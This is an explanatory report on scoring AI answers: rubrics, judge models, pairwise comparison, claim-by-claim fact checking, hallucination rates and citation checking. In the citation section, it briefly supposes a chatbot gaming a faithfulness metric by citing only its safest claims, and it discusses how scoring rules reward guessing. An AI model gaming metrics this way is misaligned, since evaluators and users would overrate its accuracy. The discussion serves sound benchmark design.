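Experts can't foresee every way an answer will be good or bad, so they need to test a draft rubric. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) offer a procedure for rubrics that models write, though experts could use much of it too. They collect eight sample answers to a question and check how many meet each criterion. If more than two answers meet a criterion, a language model splits it into narrower ones. If all eight answers in the warfarin example met "Mentions an interaction", that criterion wouldn't distinguish between them. "Says that the interaction raises the risk of bleeding" and "Says when she needs a test" would probably work better.

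Shen and colleagues also remove criteria that overlap and criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a stronger model's. They reason that a criterion favouring the weaker model probably rewards the wrong thing. This preference is a useful warning sign, but a poor reason for experts to delete a criterion automatically, since a weaker model will sometimes give the better answer.

Some designers don't let rubric writers see any answers at first. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had two people independently write criteria from the question alone, so that they wouldn't build the rubric around an answer they liked. A senior reviewer merged the two versions, kept what both writers agreed on and removed subjective or inessential items. The team tried the criteria on a selection of answers only after this. This order seems sensible for experts in general. They can still add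 a criterion if an answer reveals a gap, provided they would have defended that criterion before seeing the answer.

When designers revise a rubric, they have to regrade earlier answers. Otherwise, a model tested in March and another tested in June may have been graded by different standards. Nagl recommends that examiners keep one numbered version of a rubric and apply every correction to every script.

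### Errors that should fail an answer

Adding up points lets good advice compensate for bad. The answer that told the mother to stop her warfarin scored 43%, or 6 of 14 points, even though following it could lead to a stroke. An answer that only told her to ask a pharmacist and named two warning signs of bleeding would earn the same score, though its only fault is that it is incomplete.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, describes HealthBench's scoring as compensatory for this reason. Its own scoring uses a threshold and requires an answer to satisfy criteria together, so strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. Sharma and colleagues keep the ordinary sum but report mandatory and optional criteria separately, because a score of 60% can mean either that an answer lacks something essential or that it is sound but unpolished.

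Each error by the judge model matters more under a strict pass mark. Suppose an answer must meet four mandatory criteria and the judge model wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that an answer does meet. If these errors are independent, the chance that a perfect answer fails is 1 − .95⁴, or about 19%. Under ordinary scoring, the same errors would lower the answer's score by a few points. Designers who want an automatic fail should therefore reserve it for a few dangerous mistakes in answers and have a person check those verdicts.

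### Fine criteria, coarse criteria and partial credit

Benchmarks differ in how finely they divide an answer. ClinConsensus has exactly 30 criteria for every case, while HealthBench has a median of 11 per conversation. Narrow criteria make verdicts easier to check and can distinguish between answers that look similar. But a fixed number may force experts to pad the rubric for a simple case or compress it for a complicated one.

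Narrow criteria can also reward the same content twice. If one criterion requires two warning signs of bleeding and another requires a mention of black stools, mentioning black stools counts towards both. Shen and colleagues measure how often criteria are met together and give correlated criteria less weight. Experts can get some of the same benefit by checking, for each pair of criteria, whether an answer could easily meet one without meeting the other.

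Partial credit is another way to capture small differences. Sharma and colleagues compared a two-level scheme (met or not met) with a three-level one that gives half the points when an answer partly satisfies a criterion. Judge models' macro-F1 against human graders was between .72 and .76 with two levels and between .53 and .57 with three. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to distinguish between agents.

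The comparison makes partial credit look worse than it is, since graders have more ways to disagree when they choose among three verdicts. But the extra level didn't change the ranking, with Google's Gemini agent first, OpenAI's second and Perplexity's third under both schemes. Splitting a criterion in two is often a better solution. If a rubric requires two warning signs, it could give one point for each, so the grader wouldn't have to decide whether an answer that names only one "partly" meets the criterion.

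### Alternative answers and follow-on errors

A list of required facts works badly when experts can defend opposite conclusions. Under German examination law, examiners may not mark a defensible solution wrong, though Nagl adds that they may still give it fewer points if its arguments are weak. A rubric can follow the same principle by giving points for the argument. For the contract question, competent lawyers on either side could meet the criterion "Takes a position on whether the clause is valid and supports it with a relevant rule", whereas half of them would lose points under "Concludes that the clause is void".

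With this wording, the judge model also has to decide whether a rule is relevant. Nagl suggests writing out a separate path for each solution the experts can foresee and having the judge model flag any other solution for a human examiner. In a benchmark with thousands of answers, someone has to set aside time to review the flagged ones.

A rubric can also penalise an answer several times for one early mistake. Suppose an answer treats a lease as a sale and then applies the law of sales correctly. If the rubric has one criterion for the type of contract and four for the rules on leases, the answer fails all five. Under German law, the four later failures count as follow-on errors. Examiners may not use them to penalise the original mistake again, though they may decide how much weight a follow-on error still carries. To avoid repeated penalties, a designer could write the later criteria as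 "Applies the rules that fit the type of contract the answer has chosen".

Shi and colleagues apply a stricter rule in their case-analysis tasks, where an answer gets credit for reasoning only if its steps follow the correct logical order. Under this rule, the reasoning scores of leading models fell by more than 6 to 8%. The rule suits a benchmark of legal reasoning, where a correct conclusion reached by luck shouldn't earn full marks, but it could penalise an early mistake several times. Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader on either defensible alternatives or follow-on errors, so it's unclear how well judge models handle them, even with a carefully written rubric.

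### Rubrics that models write

Having a model write rubrics could save the thousands of hours that experts spend on them. Zhang and colleagues tested how well this works on 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. The questions covered general chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following and safety. Seven judge models chose between the two answers in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with a rubric that people had written. The table shows how often four of the models agreed with people's choice.

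| Judge model | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from own to human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 points |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 points |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 points |

Zhang and colleagues found an accuracy gap of about 27 percentage points between human-written and model-written rubrics. The judge model and grading procedure were the same for both, so the difference comes from the criteria. Sampling more model-written rubrics didn't help GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy went from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with only two human-written criteria per question, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubric.

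When models wrote the criteria, they often missed what was unusual about a question. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" but gave no interest rate. The human criteria required the answer to notice this and ask for the rate, while the model-written criteria checked the arithmetic. As a result, the judge model preferred an answer that assumed a rate of 3% over one that asked for it. The same failure could matter a good deal in news, where a question about who broke a ceasefire may rest on a false assumption that there was one.

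Across five methods of generating rubrics, the models' criteria covered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the models' criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh because some may be reasonable requirements that the human writers left out. The accuracy figures are stronger evidence against the models' rubrics, because they show that these rubrics led to worse choices.

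The gap is probably smaller than 27 points on everyday questions, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs of answers. In many of them, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, so some judge models did worse than chance without a rubric. The newest models tested date from early 2026, and later ones may write better criteria. Even with human rubrics, accuracy levelled off at about 85%, partly because judge models failed to apply criteria that they had correctly identified as essential.

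Shen and colleagues show that models write much better rubrics if they see some answers first. On a set of 350 difficult pairs, GPT-4o chose the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric. With criteria it wrote from the question alone, its accuracy fell to 42.9%. When it saw eight sample answers before writing, its accuracy rose to 66.8%, and the full procedure of splitting, filtering and reweighting raised it to 73.3%. The human writers in Zhang and colleagues' study produced useful criteria without seeing the answers. The two studies used different questions, but together they suggest that the hardest part for models is imagining how an answer might go wrong.

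When teams combine experts and models, the order in which they work may matter. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, a financial expert drafts each rubric, GPT-5.4 refines it, at least three other experts review it, and the organisers approve the final version. The expert therefore sets the priorities before the model contributes. Sharma and colleagues avoid model drafts because they worry that experts who only review a draft will become anchored to it. For example, an expert checking 15 plausible criteria about arithmetic may not notice that none covers the missing interest rate. Agreement also dropped after a model rewrote Sharma and colleagues' criteria, which is another reason for experts to compare a refined rubric with the original line by line.

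### The case for comparing answers in pairs

Writing a rubric assumes that experts can put their judgement into words. They may be better at recognising a good answer than at describing one, in which case benchmark designers could show them two answers and ask which is better, a method called pairwise comparison. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, found that this worked far better than rubrics for legal documents.

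In one study, 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience judged AI answers to 30 tasks of the kind that large American law firms handle, such as drafting a client email about the terms of a merger. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task, with points for structure, style and substance and deductions for faults such as invented material. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, with instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with the rubric or compared the same kinds of answers in pairs. In total, the lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

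Yang and colleagues then checked which method put the three levels in the intended order. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the correct order, .5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped and −1 for the reverse order. The average was .908 for pairwise comparison and .150 for rubrics. The median time was 1.92 minutes per comparison and 4.73 minutes per rubric score.

The gap looks much smaller in individual judgements. Lawyers preferred the answer from the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons, and their rubric scores favoured it 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Pooling judgements widens the gap. There were about 17 comparisons of each pair of levels on each task. If each comparison has a 66.9% chance of being right and the lawyers err independently, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time, compared with only about 64% if each has a 54.2% chance.

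The rubrics did badly mainly because their criteria failed to separate the answers. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. In the rest, the better answer usually got more points. Removing the penalties barely changed the result for the lawyers but substantially improved the rubric scores GPT-5.4 gave as the judge model, which suggests that designers should test negative criteria separately.

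Answers from the higher levels tended to be longer, so Yang and colleagues collected 300 more comparisons in which they reversed which answer was longer. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better answer. The lawyers' success rate was 66.9%, or 16.9 points above chance. Removing two-thirds of that margin leaves roughly 56%, close to the rubrics' 54.2%. However, this comparison understates the pairwise method's advantage, because length may have helped the rubric scores too, and a longer legal memo may be longer because it deals with more exceptions.

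The quality levels are also open to question because they came from prompts rather than from lawyers of differing ability. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience thought the differences resembled those in junior lawyers' work. As another check, GPT-5.4 compared answers in pairs, and preferred excellent to good 69 times out of 100 and good to intermediate 67 times. This check used the same method that later performed better. The rubrics may also have correctly measured something else. If all three versions of a client email covered the necessary terms, a rubric about those terms should give them similar scores, even if one version had more nuance.

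The result is still a serious problem for rubrics like these. Experienced lawyers wrote and reviewed them for the specific tasks, which is standard in the better benchmarks, yet the scores barely reflected differences that other lawyers could often see. Any team that plans to rank models by rubric score could run a similar test, in which experts compare a sample of answers in pairs and the team checks whether the rubric puts them in the same order.

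Pairwise comparison can show which of two answers about a drug interaction is better, but not that both are dangerous. Its results are also hard to challenge, because a company whose chatbot loses 60% of its comparisons can't tell whether the cause was wrong dates, missing context or a dull style. With a rubric, the company can see that an answer lost three points for leaving out ceasefire monitors' findings. It can then check whether the answer did leave them out, or argue that the criterion was unfair.

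Nagl cites this study but still defends rubrics, because when a grade has consequences, other people must be able to check the standard, how the grader applied it and who made the final decision. Yang and colleagues also think rubrics remain useful where people need to know why one answer is better. They suggest combining rubrics with comparisons, for example by giving experts a rubric to guide them as they compare answers, or by having experts compare answers first and then working out criteria that explain their choices.

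## How the accuracy of a long answer is scored

A 400-word answer about warfarin might meet every criterion in its rubric and still give a wrong dose that no criterion mentions. Designers can score the facts in a long answer in three main ways. They can compare the answer with a reference answer, check it against a list of facts it must or must not contain, or split it into separate claims and look each one up.

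### Comparing an answer with an expert's

A judge model needs less knowledge of its own if an expert has already written a correct answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how much this helps. For a set called BFF-Bench, financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, each with a full reference answer. One asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. Each question took about an hour to write and check. Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, after correcting 15 reference answers by GPT-4 that were wrong or badly reasoned.

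Six models each answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses. Three experts graded each response and failed it if any part was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then graded the rest as judges. The table shows the judges' agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa), separately for questions the judge had answered correctly and those it had got wrong.

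| Judge model | Judge was right, no reference | Judge was right, expert reference | Judge was wrong, no reference | Judge was wrong, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .46 | .59 | .16 | .81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .61 | .73 | .13 | .69 |
| Phi 4 | .48 | .67 | .03 | .56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .31 | .54 | .08 | .56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | .23 | .43 | .18 | .65 |

Without a reference, all five judges agreed less with the experts on questions they couldn't answer themselves, and for four of them the drop was large. An expert reference removed this gap for most of them, though a judge with a kappa of .56 still gives many wrong verdicts. A reference written by the judge itself helped little on these questions. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts was .13 when it used its own reference, about the same as when it had none.

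The reference has to be correct, but an expert doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' overall kappa was .69 with human references and .61 with GPT-4o answers that people had verified. It was .46 with no reference and .21 when people had edited the reference to contain an error. A team can therefore save time by having experts check a model's draft, but an error they miss may make the judge less reliable than it would be with no reference.

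These judge models are old, and current ones could probably answer many more of the questions unaided. But a benchmark hard enough to separate the best models will include questions that its judge can't answer either. The experts also designed their questions to have clear answers, so a single reference would help less with the contract question, where two lawyers can defend opposite conclusions.

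### Listing the facts an answer needs

Unlike a reference answer, a list of criteria can show which facts are essential. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues built such lists for GAMUT, a benchmark from Meta, in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026). GAMUT has 1,813 questions that people wearing smart glasses might ask about things in front of them, such as how to cook a dish. Gemini 3.1 Pro researched and drafted the criteria, and a small in-house team corrected them.

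Each question has about 15 criteria, grouped into three levels of importance that count for 60%, 30% and 10% of the score. If many different facts would be acceptable, a criterion sets a minimum, such as naming at least two of seven dishes. If the order of events matters, a separate criterion checks it.

Most rubrics treat a missing fact and a contradicted one alike, as "not met". GAMUT gives 1 point for a fact that the answer states, half a point for an imprecise version, nothing for an omission and −2 for a contradiction. The score within each level is

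$$s = \frac{M + 0.5P - 2C}{M + P + S + 2C}$$

where $M$, $P$, $S$ and $C$ are the numbers of criteria met, partly met, missing and contradicted. Suppose two answers each meet 8 of 10 criteria. If one leaves out the other two facts, it scores .80. If the other gets those two facts wrong, it scores (8 − 4) / (8 + 4), or .33.

Omissions were much more common than contradictions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 58.7%, but left out 29.2% of the facts and contradicted 4.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted the fewest of the 14 models, 2.6%, but came third because it left out 38.6%. It would have ranked first if the benchmark had counted only contradictions. Some omissions occurred because a model didn't recognise the object in the picture. Scores rose by about 7 to 22 points when the question named the object.

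GAMUT can miss false statements, because an invented detail doesn't lower the score if no criterion covers it. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the criteria and also came first in the test. The ranking was the same when Claude Opus 4.8 acted as judge, so favouritism in the grading is unlikely. But Claude used the same criteria, which may favour the kinds of facts that Gemini tends to include.

### Splitting an answer into claims

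To catch errors that nobody anticipated, a grader has to check every claim in the answer. *Truthful AI* (2021) proposed evaluating long statements one claim at a time. FActScore (2023) automated this and scored each answer by the share of its claims that a reliable source supports. In 2024, SAFE added web searches, and VeriScore filtered out opinions and other statements that a search could not confirm or refute.

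Suppose a chatbot writes, "The ceasefire began on 3 March but collapsed two days later, which was a tragedy." A typical checker would process the sentence as follows:

1. A model splits it into three claims: the ceasefire began on 3 March, it collapsed two days later, and this was a tragedy.
2. The model drops the third claim because it is an opinion.
3. It rewrites the second so that it makes sense alone: "The ceasefire that began on 3 March collapsed on 5 March." It would also add the name of the country.
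4. A program searches the web for each remaining claim.
5. A model compares each claim with the search results and labels it supported or unsupported.
6. The program divides the number of supported claims by the total. If the results confirm the starting date but put the collapse on 7 March, the score is 1 out of 2, or 50%.

Searching for every claim separately is slow, and many of the searches find the same pages. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to group claims about the same person, place or event. If the model is confident about a whole group, it gives verdicts without searching. Otherwise it searches, writes a short note on what it found and uses the note for the related claims. The paper compared the model with older checkers on answers whose claims people had already labelled.

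| Checker | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims wrongly passed | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (2023) | 35.9 | 47% | .65 |
| SAFE (2024) | 106.9 | 66% | .62 |
| VeriScore (2024) | 19.2 | 50% | .61 |
| VeriFastScore (2025) | 15.6 | 36% | .65 |
| EAVer (2026) | 3.1 | 36% | .74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 42% | .72 |

Even the best checkers accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. If 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 claims were unsupported, such a checker would catch only about 64 of them, so the chatbot could look considerably more accurate than it is. Wrongly rejecting true claims raises the measured error rate, but the two kinds of mistake may not cancel out.

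Without searching, Claude Opus 4.8 had a higher macro-F1 than any of the older checkers in the table. A strong model's own knowledge can apparently replace a lot of searching, at least for facts that were settled before its training. Checkers have more trouble when the evidence is scattered. In Song's doctoral thesis, which tested them on claims from books about history and politics, OpenAI's Deep Research chose the correct verdict from three options 63.89% of the time.

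### What splitting can lose

Splitting a sentence into claims can change its meaning, though this seems rare in simple texts. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers, including biographies. Only one claim misstated the original. Another 13 were accurate but made no sense without the surrounding text, for instance because they used "he" without naming anyone. A checker that searches for such a claim may find the wrong person.

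Explanations are harder to split into separate claims than biographies. *VERISCORE* (2024) found that FActScore's claims from biographies averaged 7 words, while claims from GPT-4's answers to requests for explanations averaged 12. Long claims often get an inconclusive verdict, and checking their parts may not show whether the whole claim is true. For example, "The air strike ended the ceasefire" contains two smaller claims, that there was an air strike and that the ceasefire ended. If the ceasefire had collapsed the day before the strike, both would be true but the full claim would be false.

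Vague claims are hard to score because they can be read in several ways. An answer that says a government "backed" the ceasefire could mean that the government voted for it, paid for monitors or merely welcomed it in a speech. *Truthful AI* suggests weighting the possible readings and scoring each one. It also recommends deciding what a statement claims before deciding whether it is true, so that all graders check the same thing. A benchmark could do this by having an expert approve the list of claims before the judge model checks them.

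A series of true claims can also give a false account if the events are in the wrong order. If one army shelled a town and the other fired rockets in reply, reversing the order changes who appears to have broken the ceasefire. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested whether checkers can detect this. The researchers took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and used a model to rearrange the events into misleading versions. They measured how often a checker scored the accurate summary above a misleading one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

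FActScore reached 50.5%, while GPT-4o mini, the model it used for its verdicts, reached 64.2% when judging the whole summary at once. A newer model would probably do better with the whole text, but it couldn't help a checker that looks at each event separately and ignores the order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan added a check on the order of events, which improved on the existing claim-by-claim checkers by more than 8 points.

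Scoring an answer by the percentage of its claims that are true doesn't penalize omissions, which is the simplest gap in the method. The answer "Warfarin slows blood clotting" scores 100% because its only claim is true, but it doesn't help the mother decide whether to take an antibiotic.

### Errors per claim and errors per answer

The same verdicts can produce very different scores depending on what the benchmark counts. Suppose every claim a chatbot makes has a 2% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. The chance that an answer with $n$ claims contains at least one error is

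$$1 - 0.98^n$$

If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that an answer contains at least one error is 18% with ten claims and 45% with thirty. A chatbot that writes the longer answers would therefore look two and a half times as unreliable when whole answers are scored, although its claims are just as accurate. To interpret an error rate for news chatbots, such as NewsBench's, readers need to know whether it counts claims or answers, and how long the answers were.

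An error rate per claim depends on how finely the checker splits the answer into claims. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran several checkers on the same 380 answers in *ElementCheck*. SAFE checked an average of 94 claims per answer, VeriScore 34 and a newer system called FastFact 17. If an answer contained one error and each checker counted it once, the error rate would be 1.1% with SAFE, 2.9% with VeriScore and 5.9% with FastFact. Claim-level scores from different checkers are therefore not comparable. Wang and colleagues' own method keeps sentences whole and examines the parts separately only when a sentence is complicated.

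Some benchmarks deliberately fail an answer for a single fault. GDP.pdf tests models on long professional documents, with 1,275 criteria across 100 tasks. An answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion for its task. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 33.2%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. The score is low partly because each task has about 13 criteria. If failures were independent, a model that met 92% of the criteria would get roughly the same score. Failures probably cluster in the hardest tasks, in which case GPT-6 Astra would have met a smaller share of the criteria.

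In a test of 120 legal tasks, Artificial Analysis gives no credit for a document that meets every criterion but contains a "material" hallucination, meaning an invention that matters. Accurate citations elsewhere in a legal brief do little to make up for an invented precedent. Where errors vary more in seriousness, designers can report the share of claims that are wrong, the share of answers with a serious error, and the average answer length.

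### Guesses and refusals

Guessing pays in free-text tests, as in multiple-choice ones, if a wrong answer costs no more than a refusal. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that this encourages developers to build models that attempt every question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $k$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right gains $p - k(1-p)$ on average by answering, so it should answer only if

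$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. If the penalty is 3 points, it should be more than 75% sure. The higher penalty may be better for questions about drug interactions.

Artificial Analysis uses a penalty of 1 in AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions that models answer without searching the web. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The company also reports what it calls a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

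$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This formula leaves out right answers. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of all its answers are wrong.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The table adds Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest net score. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

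| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has by far the most right answers, but it gives about six times as many wrong ones as Gemini 4 Argon. Someone who checks important facts anyway might prefer Fable, while someone who won't check them may be safer with Argon. A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates at 8%.

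Developers can change how often a model guesses without changing much of what it knows. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The formula counts a wrong answer the same way whether the model was guessing or was confident in it.

Companies also use the term "hallucination rate" for different numbers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and then, within hours, 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. Both figures are far below 51%, so OpenAI must have used different questions, a different formula or both. A rate means little unless the developer also states its numerator and denominator.

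AA-Omniscience tests short answers, whereas a long answer can decline one part of a question and answer the rest. If a chatbot writes, "I couldn't confirm who fired first", a claim checker may find no claim to check and leave the answer's score unchanged. Under a rubric that requires the name of the army that fired first, the fact would count as missing. But if monitors haven't reported who fired first, declining to name an army is correct, so the expert has to write that into the rubric.

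### Facts that change with the news

A reference answer about a ceasefire can become outdated within days. A judge model that still uses it will tend to reject accurate answers and accept outdated ones. In Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, judges with a false reference erred mainly by rejecting correct answers. Removing the reference wouldn't solve the problem, because a judge model without web search doesn't know what has happened since its training. GPT-4o had the same limitation on the questions it couldn't answer.

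Designers can avoid much of this by recording when an expert last confirmed each reference answer and when the chatbot gave each of its answers. The judge can then use the reference that was correct when the chatbot answered. Including a date in the question also helps, because the answer to "Who controlled the town on 5 March?" is less likely to change than the answer to "Who controls the town?" But a benchmark of news answers also needs some undated questions, because readers ask them and they show whether a chatbot is relying on old information.

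Replacing questions makes scores harder to compare over time. Artificial Analysis (2026) updated AA-Omniscience in October by removing questions that had become too easy, adding new ones and revising some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models' scores fell as a result, although the models hadn't changed. A news benchmark has to replace its questions much more often, so chatbots can be compared fairly only if they all answer the same questions at about the same time.

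Claim checkers that search the web can have the opposite problem of using evidence published after the answer. A checker run in June on an answer from March may reject a casualty count that was the best available figure at the time. Limiting the search to pages published before the answer prevents this but hides later corrections. Graders can instead record one verdict on whether the claim matched the evidence available at the time and another on whether it later proved false. A chatbot that repeated the official count in March would pass on the first verdict even if investigators revised the number in May.

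## How sources and citations are scored

Many benchmarks report a single score for "sourcing", which can combine several faults. Designers can separate these faults by asking four questions about an answer's sources.

| Question | How to check | Who or what can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited page exist? | Open the link, and look up dead ones in a web archive | A program |
| Does the page support the claim? | Read the page and compare it with the claim | A judge model, with people checking a sample |
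| Does every claim that needs a source have one? | List the claims and mark those without a citation | A judge model, once an expert has said which claims need sources |
| Is the source a good one? | Find out who published it, when and on what evidence | Experts, or a judge model applying their criteria |

### Whether the page exists

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a program that requests each cited address and looks up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The program classes a dead link as stale if the archive has a copy, which shows that the page once existed, and as hallucinated if it has none. Across ten models and research agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, 5 to 18% of links were dead and 3 to 13% were hallucinated.

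Distinguishing stale links from hallucinated ones helps developers decide what to fix. Every dead link from four of the OpenAI models was hallucinated, while about two-thirds of those from OpenAI's deep research agent were stale, so a fresher search index would help the agent more than those models. The classification can be wrong, because a real page that the archive never saved looks like an invented one. Some live sites also block automated visitors, and a crude program would count them as dead.

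Models can correct most of these errors if they have a tool for checking links as they write. With Rao and colleagues' tool, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tool couldn't classify 10 to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and blocked access.

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes an earlier test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, in which links were much worse. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search engines, making 1,600 queries in all. They asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, and graded the replies by hand. More than 60% of the replies were wrong, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Across its 200 queries, Grok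 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 replies.

The researchers ran each query once, and few readers use a chatbot to trace a quotation. However, the researchers had chosen excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in the first three results, so the task was fair for a search engine. The 60% figure isn't comparable with the newer rates of dead links, because it also includes working links to the wrong article.

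Some chatbots linked to copies of articles on Yahoo News or AOL instead of the originals. Benchmark designers have to decide whether to count this as an error. The copy may support the claim just as well, but the newspaper that did the reporting loses a visitor.

### Whether the page supports the claim

Most links from recent models work, but the pages often don't support what the models write. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. A program paired each sentence in the models' reports with its citation and downloaded the cited page. A judge model then decided whether the page was on the right subject and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows the results for five of the models.

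| Model | Link works | Page is on the right subject | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's links nearly always lead to a relevant page, but fewer than half of the pages support the claims, so a reader who only spot-checks the links for relevance might wrongly conclude that the report is well sourced. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's cited pages that supported its claims fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80% to 58%. They suspect that models which read many pages mix up which fact came from which page.

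The method may understate support. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not be meant to cover. This would particularly lower the scores of models that cite once per paragraph. The judge model also failed any claim it was uncertain about.

Checking whether a source supports a claim doesn't seem to need an expensive judge model. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations, many with planted errors. One claim called the Taylor series a finite sum, while the cited calculus textbook defines it as an infinite one. The citation is relevant because the page covers the right subject, but it doesn't support the claim. The judges' agreement with human-reviewed verdicts on support ranged from a kappa of .58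 to .70. GPT-5-mini scored .65 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored .70, at roughly 23 times the price. The differences in accuracy between the judges were within the margin of error.

The judges did worse on relevance, with kappas as low as .32, although relevance seems easier to judge. Disagreements most often arose when a page was on the right subject but contradicted the claim, because the criterion didn't say clearly whether such a page was relevant. Clarifying the criterion might help more than using a more expensive model. Leung and colleagues also found that judges with similar accuracy differed in leniency, so changing a benchmark's judge could raise or lower every chatbot's score. These kappas may be somewhat too high, because the human reviewer started from the verdicts of six models, two of which were among the judges tested.

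### Claims without a citation

A support rate usually covers only the claims that have a citation. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) therefore reports two figures:

$$\text{citation faithfulness} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{claims with a link}} \qquad \text{groundedness} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

Suppose an answer about the ceasefire makes ten claims and cites a page for four of them, and each page supports the claim it is cited for. The answer's citation faithfulness is 100%, but its groundedness is 40%. A chatbot could get a perfect faithfulness score by citing sources only for its safest claims.

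Groundedness has the opposite problem, because it penalises answers that don't cite sources for common knowledge. Few people need a source for the fact that warfarin slows blood clotting, but they might want one for how soon the mother needs a blood test. An expert can mark in the rubric which claims need sources, so the judge model only has to look for a citation beside each one.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four AI search engines, found that about one in nine answers to health questions had no citations.

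### Google's AI Overviews on medical questions

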